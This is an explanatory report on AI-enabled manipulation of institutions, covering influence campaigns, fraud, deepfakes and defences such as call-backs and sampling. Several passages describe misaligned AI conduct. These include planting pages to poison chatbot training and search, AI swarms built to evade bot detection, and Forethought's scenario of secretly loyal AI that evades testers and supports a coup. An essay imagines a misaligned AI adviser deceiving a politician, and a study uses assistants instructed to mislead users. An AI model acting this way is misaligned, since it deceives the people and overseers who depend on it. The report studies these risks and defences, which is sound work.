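An incident here is a deliberate, deceptive action by one or more hostile groups, and several related incidents can make up one campaign. The 540 incidents involved about 43,000 texts, recordings and videos, an average of roughly 80 each. The AI label covers uses such as translating an article, drawing a cartoon, cloning a voice and running fake accounts. An incident in which AI only translated a post counts the same as one in which it produced everything.

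EEAS describes its data as a selective sample that doesn't represent all such activity. EEAS doesn't monitor every region or language. About 88% of the material came from X, partly because X's data is easier to obtain than other platforms' data. EEAS attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It didn't attribute the other 65%, but those incidents showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks.

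Some of the increase in AI cases could also come from analysts getting better at spotting AI or looking for it more often, rather than from operators using it more. The true share could still be higher than 27%, because well-written AI text leaves no reliable trace. American fraud figures probably miss most AI-written emails for the same reason. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, writes in the foreword that the use of AI has "increased exponentially". The two annual figures show a large rise, but they are too few to show whether it is exponential.

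None of this measures what the incidents achieved, but EEAS considers much of the AI-generated material low-quality, with little engagement from real users and limited overall impact. Two prolific Russian operations, Storm-1516 and Overload, made AI videos that average viewers could easily recognise as fake.

### Writing for chatbots instead of people

A campaign that can't attract human readers might still reach people through chatbots. EEAS calls this "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). A false claim that appears on enough websites may become part of what a model learns in training. Many chatbots also search the web to answer questions, and may find a planted page. This second route is quicker because it doesn't depend on a new model being trained.

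Planted pages should work best on obscure subjects. If thousands of reliable articles cover an event, a few hundred false ones will probably go unnoticed. But if someone asks about a rumour that no newspaper has examined, the planted pages may be the only ones that mention it. A false story copied to fifty websites can also look like it has fifty sources, just as Ruth's four complaints look like they came from four unhappy colleagues.

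The main suspect is Portal Kombat, one of the most prolific Russian networks, which publishes masses of low-quality pages in many languages. EEAS says only that the network is "suspected" of trying to influence AI training data, although the foreword presents the practice as fact. An operator might also publish this much text in many languages because they were paid by the page or hoped to appear in ordinary search results.

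According to Meta, the Burke Institute's operators tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on genuine academic websites. Such papers may be harder to filter out. Brandt describes the tactic as a way to gain credibility with people, but a chatbot searching for research might also find the papers.

Researchers cannot tell from the number of planted pages whether chatbots repeat the pages' claims. To find out, they would have to ask several chatbots about a network's false claims, in several languages, and record which answers repeat the claims and which pages those answers cite. They would also need to separate answers that endorse a claim from answers that mention it to correct it.

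### Does any of this change opinions?

Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, distinguishes between producing content and changing opinion. AI has clearly made content easier to produce, but changing opinion requires people to see the content, pay attention to it and come to think something they otherwise would not have.

*Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from SKEMA Publika, a French business school's think tank, argues for a stricter standard, under which influence can be judged only by changes in behaviour, compared with what would probably have happened without the campaign. Suppose support for Ukraine among a news site's regular readers falls from 50% to 44% while the site is running articles by fake journalists. The campaign's bosses would report a six-point success. But if support fell from 50% to 45% among similar readers of a site that ran no such articles, it would probably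 have fallen five points anyway. The articles might explain the remaining point, if the two groups of readers really are alike. None of the reports on Dark Clark, Bogus Bylines or the Burke Institute includes such a comparison.

The laboratory evidence doesn't show what these campaigns achieve, because participants in the British experiments were paid to have a conversation, while someone scrolling past a comment gives it a second or two. AI swarms, in which many agents with lasting identities coordinate and adapt, might hold long conversations with strangers, but the cases OpenAI has published involve posts, articles and forgeries.

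When OpenAI reported its first cases in 2024, Jake Williams, a former hacker for America's National Security Agency, told Dark Reading that text-based campaigns were largely ineffective because people were reading less, especially on sites without a reputation. He worried more about images and video, but the videos that EEAS described in 2025 were crude and don't yet support that concern. Bogus Bylines avoided the reputation problem by publishing on established sites, though nobody has shown that their readers were persuaded.

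Some of these campaigns may not have needed to persuade the public. The Bolivian government had to deny a rumour about its water supply during a crisis. If the operators' account is accurate, a Peruvian school spent lesson time on an event that a foreign government wanted to exploit, without anyone at the school changing their view of Ukraine.

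## Could AI-enabled manipulation weaken institutions as a whole?

A school that holds an event because of a forged email can open as usual the next day, but some researchers fear that repeated manipulation could leave courts, regulators, universities and newspapers unable to do their work, or unable to convince anyone that they do it honestly. Institutions are lasting bodies or procedures that people rely on for decisions or knowledge, so they can fail by deciding badly or by losing people's confidence.

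Different writers have made different parts of this case. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Institutions decide partly by signals that used to be costly to fake, such as a detailed report, a pile of letters or a recording.
2. AI makes these signals cheap to fake.
3. Institutions adapt more slowly than the people who attack them.
4. The resulting errors cost institutions the public's trust, or let a few people capture them.

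The conclusion needs all four, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

### How far institutions rely on appearances

A signal is informative when it is harder for a dishonest sender to produce than for an honest one. A scientist who has run an experiment can write it up fairly quickly, but faking one used to take the skill and patience to invent methods, data and figures that specialists would believe. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in science, describes this as a correlation between looking convincing and being true, and argues that generative AI breaks it because developers optimise these systems to produce whatever a human judge finds plausible. Each further scientific abstract costs almost nothing to generate, and in one test the paper cites, reviewers mistook 32% of those written by ChatGPT for genuine ones.

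An invented example shows the combined effect of more fabricated papers and more convincing ones. Suppose a journal receives 950 honest papers and 50 fabricated ones a year, and its editors reject 40 of the fabricated ones because they look careless. Of the 960 papers sent to expert reviewers, about 1% are fabricated. Now suppose that AI raises the number of fabricated papers to 500 and makes most of them look respectable, so the editors reject only 100. The reviewers then receive 1,350 papers, about 30% of them fabricated. The editors are applying the same standards, but reviewers can no longer assume that a paper they receive describes a real experiment.

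The main objection is that serious institutions don't rely on appearances alone. Courts let the other side question a witness, auditors write to the bank to confirm a balance, and scientists can try to repeat an experiment. Some signals were also easy to fake long before language models, as the millions of fake comments on net neutrality showed in 2017.

Checking limits the problem but doesn't remove it, because checking takes time. An institution has to choose what to check, and it usually chooses by appearance. An inspector who can visit 50 sites a week and receives 5,000 complaints will start with those that look detailed and credible. Fake complaints can therefore use up the inspector's visits or keep a real complaint from being investigated, even if a visit would expose every fake.

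### How cheap faking has become

The evidence that AI cuts the cost of faking is stronger, and much of it comes from the frauds and campaigns already described, such as tailored phishing emails that cost a few cents each. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) also describes a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI. A survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

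Most deceptions need more than convincing text. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite experiments in which small language models on ordinary computers wrote short political messages in the voice of an invented person. They caution that these experiments don't establish the cost of a complete influence campaign, which also needs accounts, local contacts and people who understand the audience. Fraudsters still need bank accounts, and the Russians behind Dark Clark still paid researchers.

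AI models perform much less well in many African languages than in English because there is less data to train them on, which makes manipulation campaigns in those languages harder to automate. But the shortage of data also weakens the software that platforms use to detect such campaigns, and an attacker can hire a local editor to correct a model's text.

Costs therefore fall most for written material that nobody follows up, such as a comment or a reference. They fall much less for anything that requires a person whom others can question or a record built up over years.

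### Who adapts faster?

Very little research has measured whether institutions adapt more slowly than attackers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI may develop faster than regulators can respond. For example, a firm must follow rules on wages, safety and social security for each person it hires, but faces few equivalent rules when AI does the work. This is only indirect evidence about manipulation. Fraud reporting is a closer example. Criminals used a cloned voice to steal $35 million through a Hong Kong branch manager in 2020, but the FBI did not count AI-related complaints separately until its report for 2025.

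An institution is exposed from the time attackers find a weakness until the weakness is fixed, so the speed of each side matters. Suppose attackers find a new weakness every six months and a public body takes four months to fix each one. The body is exposed two-thirds of the time. If AI helps attackers find a new weakness every three months, the body always has at least one unfixed weakness, even though its staff work as fast as before.

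But one defence can protect an institution against many tricks. A finance department that confirms each new payment by ringing a number it already holds is protected against forged emails, cloned voices and fake video calls, and probably against tricks nobody has tried yet. Attackers also adapt more slowly than this argument assumes. Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT to write reports to impress their superiors, and those reports helped investigators expose them.

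General rules of this kind work best where an institution knows whom it should be dealing with. A public consultation has to accept comments from strangers, and a newspaper has to take tips from them. Both could demand more proof of identity, but that would turn away some honest people as well as fakes. The premise is most plausible for institutions that have to stay open to strangers to do their work.

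### AI swarms

An AI swarm would be the hardest attacker for such an institution to keep up with. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people respond, need very little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

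Older networks of automated accounts, or botnets, repeat the same messages on a schedule, so investigators can find them by looking for accounts that behave too similarly. A swarm of AI agents could avoid this kind of detection. For example, 500 agents could join a city's parenting, football and gardening groups a year before an election and chat about the usual topics, each in its own style. In the final month, some could claim that a relative's postal vote went missing and others could say they had heard the same, while the operator's software dropped whichever versions of the story people ignored.

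Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think this would work because people judge what is normal by what others around them seem to believe. It would also undermine the accuracy of crowds, which comes from averaging many independent guesses so that much of their error cancels out. If 100 people independently estimate something with a typical error of 20 points, their average will typically be off by only about 2 points, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of people (20 / √100). If all 100 accounts repeat one operator's view, the average is no more accurate than a single guess, but a reader who sees 100 names still feels justified in trusting it as much as 100 independent opinions.

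They describe several ways this could hurt institutions. A swarm could harass officials, journalists or whistleblowers until they withdraw from public life. It could accuse genuine users of being bots. It could also spread doubts about electoral commissions, courts or statistics offices until enough people thought it reasonable to postpone an election or reject its result. They present these effects as conditional on how platforms rank and police posts.

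The weakening of institutions as a whole by AI-enabled manipulation is so far mostly a forecast. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They rank the possibilities in four levels, which can be compared with the known cases.

| Level | What the AI does | What is on record |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates or varies messages for human operators | Common in the cases that OpenAI and the EU have reported |
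| Coordinated personas | Helps to maintain several identities, while people direct them | Iran's seven invented journalists come close |
| Adaptive campaign | Several agents change messages and targets as people react, with less supervision | No documented campaign at scale; in AISI's hacking test, one agent used several fake identities to press a maintainer |
| Goal-revising swarm | The agents also change the campaign's intermediate aims and divide the work among themselves | Speculative |

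They expect mixed campaigns before autonomous ones, with people supplying local knowledge, established accounts and judgement, and AI supplying volume and translation.

Their paper concerns Africa, where limited internet access restricts how many people a swarm could reach directly. About 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Radio was the most widely used source of news across the 38 countries in one survey. But the people online include many journalists, civil servants and politicians. A planted story can pass from them to a radio programme and then to listeners who never see the account that started it, or any clue that it was fake. Officials may also mistake the opinions of invented users for those of the whole country.

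### When real evidence is dismissed as fake

The possibility of convincing fakes could also harm institutions, even when nobody makes one. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a guilty person gains once people know that such fakes exist, because he can then claim that genuine evidence against him is fake.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies this to the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes. A commander recorded giving an unlawful order may say the voice is a clone. A government may call footage of beaten prisoners fake. Such claims can be useful even if the judges never believe them, presumably because the prosecution must spend time and money proving that the recording is authentic.

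The best experimental evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five preregistered experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some read about it, and in two of the experiments others watched a video. They then saw either no response from the politician or one written by the researchers, and rated how much they would support the politician.

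The researchers tested two ways for a politician to falsely claim that a story is fake. One appealed to uncertainty by suggesting that people can't know what's true these days. The other rallied supporters by blaming the politician's opponents. The table shows how much each raised support compared with saying nothing, in standard deviations. Political psychologists generally call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

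| Experiment | Scandal shown as | Appeal to uncertainty | Rallying supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Text | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| February 2021 | Video | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| November 2022 | Text | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| November 2022 | Video | No clear effect | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a claim of fakery. Claiming fakery also worked better than apologising. In another experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the benefit of claiming fakery.

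Much of this dividend may have little to do with AI. The gains were largest for written stories, which politicians could call fake long before deepfakes existed. In an experiment that compared the two responses, claiming misinformation was at least as effective as simply denying the story, so part of the benefit may come from the denial itself. The claims also didn't consistently make people believe the scandal less. Some participants may have welcomed a reason to keep supporting a politician they still thought was guilty.

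It is reassuring that these claims mostly did not work against video, but this is also the finding most likely to be out of date. The share of participants who had not heard of software that fakes video fell from 22% in early 2021 to 8% in late 2022, and convincing fakes have become much easier to make since then. Schiff and colleagues suggest growing awareness as one possible reason why rallying worked against video in the later experiment, though that experiment also took place just after the 2022 American elections, when partisan feeling was high.

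People may not examine such recordings very closely. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed comments on a tweet that used an AI-generated recording against a Sudanese general. Only 10.3% of the comments raised the possibility of AI, while 37% expressed distrust of the source and 15.1% expressed support for the person in the recording. Most commenters rejected the tweet, but mainly because it clashed with their politics. The same habit that protected them from this fake would also lead them to reject a genuine recording used against a general they admired.

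### Has trust in institutions fallen because of AI?

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe a sharp decline in trust in the media, science and government that preceded AI swarms. The decline is therefore poor evidence that AI-enabled manipulation destroys trust, and a further fall could be the earlier trend continuing rather than an effect of AI. Separating the two would require a comparison, for example between similar regions, only some of which had experienced a large campaign.

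Schiff and colleagues tested whether falsely calling real stories fake reduces people's trust in the media generally. They expected that it would, but mostly found no such effect. Each participant saw only one or two of these claims, though, so the experiments can't rule out a slow loss of trust after years of hearing them.

Trust in some institutions might also rise. People who can no longer rely on what strangers post may go back to newspapers with named reporters and published corrections. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues mention signs of renewed interest in accountable journalism.

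Not every loss of trust is harmful. If a regulator has begun accepting forged evidence, people ought to trust it less. The harm comes when people stop trusting an institution that is still accurate, or keep trusting one that somebody has captured. A survey that records only the level of trust can't distinguish these cases from justified trust or distrust.

### Erosion without an attacker

Hartzog and Silbey, two law professors at Boston University, think that AI will damage institutions even if nobody uses it to manipulate them. Hendrix (2026), introducing an interview with them in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, says they believe AI does this damage while working as its makers intend. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" and gives three reasons.

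Staff who hand difficult work to AI stop practising it, and newcomers never learn it, so the institution loses expertise. Automating a decision removes the points at which somebody might have stopped to think, objected or changed the institution's course. People who deal mainly with machines also become isolated, because they have fewer of the everyday contacts through which colleagues come to share a purpose.

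A judge, for instance, has to give reasons that people can examine and challenge on appeal. If a judge merely signs what an AI system recommends, the parties may still get a correct result, but nobody has weighed their arguments.

Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" to mean the shared norms and habits of a whole field, such as law or journalism, rather than a particular court or newspaper. This is why they think a more accurate AI system would not solve the problem. Its faster results would still bypass the people whose habits sustain the field.

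Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied by asking what they are comparing AI with. According to his abstract, which Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints, they seem to compare it with courts, universities and newspapers as they ought to be. Many people who need a lawyer can't afford one, so imperfect help from a chatbot should be set against no help at all. (Perlman disclosed that Claude had helped to draft his reply.)

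Paul Horwitz, reviewing both papers for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, thinks AI is speeding up a decline in institutions that was already under way. His example is the *New York Times* in 2020, when reporters objected to a decision by the opinion editor, James Bennet, who later lost his job. Horwitz believes Bennet should have told them that the opinion pages were not their business, and that the publisher should have backed him. The dispute took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released and involved no AI. Horwitz also reads the disagreement between the two papers as one about risk. Perlman wants to weigh harms against benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey treat the possible loss as so large and hard to reverse that it justifies precaution.

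Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of today's AI, makes a more limited criticism. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, he praises their paper but thinks its argument applies to current generative systems, not to every kind of AI that someone might build.

Hartzog and Silbey argue mainly from theories of how institutions work, not from measurements of institutions before and after they adopted AI, so their phrase "death sentence" goes far beyond what they have shown. Their point about expertise is still relevant to manipulation. Planning staff who know their town will notice when an objection describes a street that doesn't exist. If they read only AI-generated summaries for five years, the office may lose that ability even if its rules and staff numbers stay the same.

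### Who gains from persuasive AI?

Manipulation could also let a few people capture an institution without destroying it. Much depends on who has the most persuasive systems.

If each side's chatbot in a referendum talks to 500,000 of the other side's supporters and changes the minds of 2% of them, each side gains and loses 10,000 votes, so the result stays the same. If only one side has such a chatbot, it gains 10,000 votes and its opponents lose 10,000, which moves the margin by 20,000. Unequal access to chatbots therefore matters more than how persuasive they are.

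At present, money alone doesn't buy a large advantage in the quality of arguments. In the British experiments, researchers brought a small, freely available model up to the level of a much larger commercial one. But as arguments become cheap to produce, other things become scarcer, such as mailing lists, advertising space and people's attention, and rich organisations can buy these. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe a related risk on social media. If AI-written posts flood a platform, its software and its users may both rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame to decide what deserves attention, which would make it harder for ordinary people to be heard.

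The companies that build AI could have a different kind of advantage. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects access to the most capable systems to become more concentrated. Rising costs may reduce the number of leading developers. Developers already use models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release the most dangerous abilities, which Forethought thinks include superhuman persuasion. Within a company, senior executives might demand unrestricted access that their own staff don't have. Withholding a dangerously persuasive system from the public would be a sensible precaution, but it would also leave very few people in control of it.

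### Leaders who no longer need to persuade anyone

Forethought's larger concern is that leaders could stop needing other people's cooperation. Even a dictator depends on soldiers who obey, officials who carry out orders and workers who keep the economy running. The Stasi, for example, relied on 189,000 informers to help control East Germany. Any of these people may refuse, and widespread refusal has stopped rulers before.

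Sufficiently capable AI could remove this limit. If AI systems replaced the soldiers and officials, and their developers trained them to obey one person above the law, that person could seize power without persuading anybody. Forethought calls such obedience singular loyalty, and thinks it could develop gradually and for respectable reasons. A president might argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and a threat from a neighbouring country might leave little time to decide what the robots should do if the president's orders are illegal.

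AI systems' loyalties could also be secret. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them make each new generation of systems secretly loyal to him, including those that later control the army's drones and tanks. Outside testers miss this because their tools are weaker than his. When the president tries to escalate a war, the project head orders the army's robots to surround the White House.

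Forethought says that all its routes to a coup require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when it published the report. The scenarios above also require governments or armies to deploy such AI widely. Forethought expects officials to examine military systems closely, and says that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent system undetected would have been very difficult with the methods of the time. Rival developers of similar strength could also act as a check on one another. The report analyses a possible future and describes no case in which any of this has happened.

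The underlying argument is still hard to dismiss, because it relies on the fact that many abuses have needed the cooperation of people who could say no, and it doesn't assume unusually wicked leaders or gullible citizens. On a much smaller scale, people in the experiments on delegated cheating often refused dishonest instructions, while the language models mostly obeyed them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a similar loss of influence that nobody plots. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably content. If taxes on AI companies' profits funded it instead, it would have less reason to listen to its citizens. They could still vote, but voting alone would have to give them the influence they now get from votes, strikes and taxes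 together.

### Could AI advisers mislead a government?

AI systems that a government consults might also mislead it. The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI adviser has been right for years, sometimes when she was wrong. She once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state then paid $40 million for emergency repairs. Now it falsely tells her that her longest-serving human adviser is working against her.

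The essay's "misaligned" AI pursues aims its makers and users don't share. In the story, it undermines a politician's trust in her adviser without having to make an impressive speech. Her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has seemed absent lately. A think tank's report, written with AI, finds fault with his past advice, and angry voters email her about the subject he told her to ignore. When she asks for the evidence in his favour, the AI shows her the weakest arguments. The sources seem independent, but most lead back to the same system.

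The essay's main point is that trusting such an adviser would usually be sensible. A politician who checked everything would work more slowly than rivals who didn't, and would gain nothing the many times the advice was good. Governments are already adopting these tools. The essay notes that in January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the Pentagon would use the chatbot Grok alongside Google's AI, and said he wanted leading models on all the department's networks.

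An experiment on conspiracy theories suggests that people don't automatically lose trust in a system that misleads them. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after an AI argued for a conspiracy theory that participants already found partly credible, and by 0.37 points after it argued against the theory. Participants also found the AI that argued for the theory more collaborative, and its arguments better. The difference in trust was small, and the researchers had not preregistered that comparison. The experiment also measured trust straight after a single chat, whereas a politician misled by an AI would have months to find out that its advice was wrong.

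The essay deliberately assumes a worst case, in which the AI is already trying to deceive the government and systems from different companies may cooperate in the lie. Without those assumptions, a rival system or a suspicious journalist might expose the deception. The essay predicts that false beliefs will survive correction, as they did among tobacco executives who went on calling smoking safe. But other people eventually established the danger and governments acted on it, though only after enormous harm, so the tobacco case gives some support to both sides.

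Human advisers have long misled leaders, so prudent leaders consult several rival advisers. A government that gave every department the same AI system would lose some of that protection. One error or hidden instruction could reach every department, and the departments' agreement would look like independent confirmation.

### The sceptical case

Sceptics can point to the Internet Research Agency's operation on Twitter in 2016. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They reply to the sceptics that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that AI could remove the limits of cost and speed on its human staff. But AI doesn't remove the difficulty of finding readers, and most of the AI-assisted campaigns that OpenAI has rated spread little further than their own accounts. Even when a conversation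 with an AI persuades people, the effect wears off. In the British experiments it fell by about 85% in ten months.

Similar fears have proved exaggerated before. After the First World War, many commentators believed that propaganda could implant opinions in a passive public. But when the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues followed voters in an Ohio county through the 1940 presidential campaign, they found that the campaign mostly reinforced what people already thought. Schiff and colleagues note that some scholars expect fake news to have similarly modest effects, because it makes up a small part of what most people read and hear.

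This history is a good reason to distrust predictions that a new medium will control people's minds. It is less useful for judging systems that can answer each person's objections, which no poster or broadcast could do. Those systems did change opinions when people agreed to talk to them. The history also has little bearing on forged evidence or loyal AI workers, since neither depends on persuading the public.

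Institutions also already check many of the things that matter most. An investment bank's back office stopped a payment that a deceived colleague had authorised, and British officials excluded 90,835 automated responses from their consultation. These cases show that an institution can survive many fakes without judging every one correctly, as long as a second person checks the important decisions. The failure rate of such checks can't be worked out from these successes, because the fakes that pass go uncounted.

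AI can also help small groups argue their case. A tenants' association can use a chatbot to answer a developer's lawyers point by point, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues accept that openly disclosed AI tools could bring more people into public life. But they doubt that honest groups could match manipulators on social media, where outrage spreads better than careful argument and honest groups can't invent supporters. The tenants have a better chance with a planning committee that must give reasons for its decision, because one sound objection can count there even if nobody shares it online.

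## Which defences can an organisation use, and do they work?

In many useful defences, staff confirm a message's claims by another route instead of judging whether it looks genuine. For example, a bank's back office can stop a fraudulent payment without recognising a cloned voice, because it checks the payment itself. The right route depends on what the manipulator is faking, which may be who is asking, how many people agree or how trustworthy a text looks. Large trials of staff training have had discouraging results. The case for simpler checks, such as ringing someone back, rests mainly on reasoning and individual frauds.

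### Confirming who is asking

Suppose Priya gets an email that appears to come from a regular supplier and gives new bank details. To make a call-back, she ignores any phone number in the email and rings the one her firm already has on file. The call reaches the real supplier, so a fraudster can't pass the check by copying the supplier's writing style or cloning its director's voice.

Calling the number on file fails if that number is false. A fraudster might write in March to "update our contact details" and send his invoice in April, so any change to the records needs its own call to the old number. The check also fails if someone can talk Priya out of making the call. Fraudsters who imitate executives often demand secrecy, and few accountants want to ring their chief executive to check that a request is really his. If the rule covers every payment above a set amount, whoever requests it,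 Priya can follow it without accusing anyone. She also has reason to be suspicious of any caller who presses her to make an exception.

A call-back can't help if the fraudster has already deceived the person who answers. If the reports about Fideuram are right, finance staff who rang the chairman would have heard him confirm the transfers. The chairman himself needed to call the group's chief executive, so senior people need the call-back rule as much as junior ones.

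Under two-person approval, a payment goes out only if a second person agrees. If each person misses one fake request in ten and they check independently, one fake in a hundred gets through. But if the second person checks properly only half the time and otherwise signs because a colleague already has, about 5.5 in a hundred get through (0.1 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1)). The second approval is much more useful when that person has to check something the first didn't, such as the contract. If a firm requires a second approval only above a certain amount, it also has to apply that limit to the running total for each recipient, because a fraudster can split one large payment into several small ones.

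Members of a public board can't check a letter by ringing a known number, since they have no number for most of the people who write to them. They can instead ask commenters to prove that they are real people. A link sent to an email address shows only that somebody reads that mailbox, and a campaign can own thousands of mailboxes. A code posted to a registered home address is much harder to intercept in bulk. An identity document or government login can show that a particular person exists and hasn't already commented. It doesn't show that this person wrote the letter, but it doesn't need to, because people are entitled to sign a letter that a campaign drafted if they agree with it.

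Requiring proof of identity reduces privacy. A nurse who wants to criticise the hospital that employs her may say nothing if she has to send a copy of her passport first. The stored copies would also be useful to the kind of fraudster who targets Priya. A separate service could instead check identities and give each person a one-time code, so that the board sees a valid code but no name. Everyone would then have to trust the service, and people could lend or sell their codes. Anyone without documents would still be excluded.

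### Confirming how many people agree

A board that receives 20,000 letters doesn't have to check them all. It can draw a few at random and ask the named senders whether they agreed to them. If a share u of the letters is unauthorised and everyone answers, the chance that all n people in the sample confirm their letters is

(1 − u)ⁿ

If 30% of the letters are unauthorised, the chance that ten out of ten replies confirm the letters is only about 3% (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). A board that gets ten out of ten can therefore be fairly confident that the share is below 30%. Ruling out a smaller share takes more replies.

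| Unauthorised share the board wants to rule out | Confirmations needed, with no denials, for a 5% risk of error |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A board can learn roughly as much from 29 replies when it has received 200,000 letters as when it has received 20,000, so a campaign can't escape the check by sending more.

The calculation assumes that everyone replies, but not everyone does. Of the 172 people contacted in Southern California, five replied, and three of those denied giving authorisation. Based on the replies alone, the unauthorised share of the sample could be anywhere from under 2%, if everyone who didn't reply had given authorisation, to 99%, if none of them had.

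Non-replies do more harm when they aren't random, and people who agreed to a letter may reply at a different rate from people who didn't. Suppose again that 30% of the letters are unauthorised. If 40% of the genuine senders reply, but only 10% of the others do because many of their addresses are dead, about 10% of the replies will be denials. The chance that ten replies are all confirmations would then be 36% instead of 3%, so the board could easily clear the batch. If the rates are reversed because people are angry at the misuse of their names, 63% of the replies will be denials, and the board will think the problem is twice as bad as it is.

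The remedy is to contact fewer people and try harder to reach each one. Following up with thirty people by post and phone until most have answered is more useful than sending one email to 172. Staff should also enclose the letter and ask whether it says what the person meant. This would catch cases like the merger website whose AI reversed a user's message.

### Checking the text itself

Software that claims to recognise AI writing can wrongly flag honest people, while those who want to avoid detection can pay for a tool that rewords AI text until it passes. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on the abstracts of scientific papers. Pangram flagged 14.9% of original abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, though some of these flags may be correct because the scientists may have used a chatbot. When abstracts had been rewritten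 by AI and then processed with a commercial rewording tool, both detectors missed more than 96% of them.

Suppose a planning office receives 900 letters written by people and 100 that a campaign generated and reworded. At GPTZero's rates, counting every flag on an original abstract as a mistake, the detector would flag about 80 of the people's letters and at most four of the campaign's. If an official threw out every flagged letter, the campaign's letters would make up a slightly larger share of the rest. Letters aren't abstracts, so the real rates could be better or worse.

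Other tests also found many detectors unreliable. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) ran five detectors on human text and on rewrites by current models. Only one scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set nine detectors so that each wrongly flagged 1% of human documents, then paraphrased those documents. Four detectors flagged 3% or fewer of the paraphrased versions, but the worst flagged 20%. A person who uses software to smooth her English could therefore be flagged as a bot. Even a perfect detector would not show a planning office whether a submission is genuine, because a resident may have used a chatbot to describe a real problem with her drains.

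Detecting manipulative wording is closer to what an organisation needs. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) tested this with AI assistants that advised simulated users on eight kinds of decision. Some assistants were honest and others were instructed to mislead. A language model that judged each conversation with a yes or a no wrongly flagged almost none of the honest assistants but missed 73% of the malicious ones. When the model instead scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted scores of about 2 or more as manipulation, it missed 20%.

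That is a large improvement, but it was the yes-or-no version that had the near-perfect record on honest assistants. A threshold as low as 2 will probably flag some ordinary enthusiasm too. The project came out of a hackathon and involved no real people. The detector did best on financial decisions, where misleading claims and pressure are easier to see than in advice about relationships or ethics.

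Smith and colleagues, whose warnings named a chatbot's tactics as it used them, also tried to build a tool that detected manipulation from the text alone, but gave up. On an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the tool scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against two human annotators, who scored only between 0.35 and 0.49 against each other. If trained people often disagree about whether a sentence is manipulative, a manager shouldn't discipline someone because software gave her email a high manipulation score.

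### Do labels help?

A label saying that AI wrote a message, which the EU's AI Act requires for some content, costs little and gives people accurate information, but it doesn't seem to make the message less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four little-discussed policies. Some saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written it, some saw one saying that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average, and AI-labelled messages were no less persuasive than unlabelled ones, though the margin of error leaves room for a reduction of at most about 1.7 points.

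Older research looks less favourable to AI. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. In another, people rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. These results are compatible if labels change people's views of the author more than their views of the policy. Gallegos and colleagues tested only short, factual messages in July 2024, and people's feelings about AI may have changed since. Labels have a more basic weakness against deliberate manipulation because they depend on the sender to apply them, and Ruth won't mark her briefing as machine-written.

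### Training staff and warning them

Many employers send staff harmless phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues report the most careful test of this, which ran for eight months in 2023 with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. They randomly assigned staff to five groups. Staff who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, only an error message.

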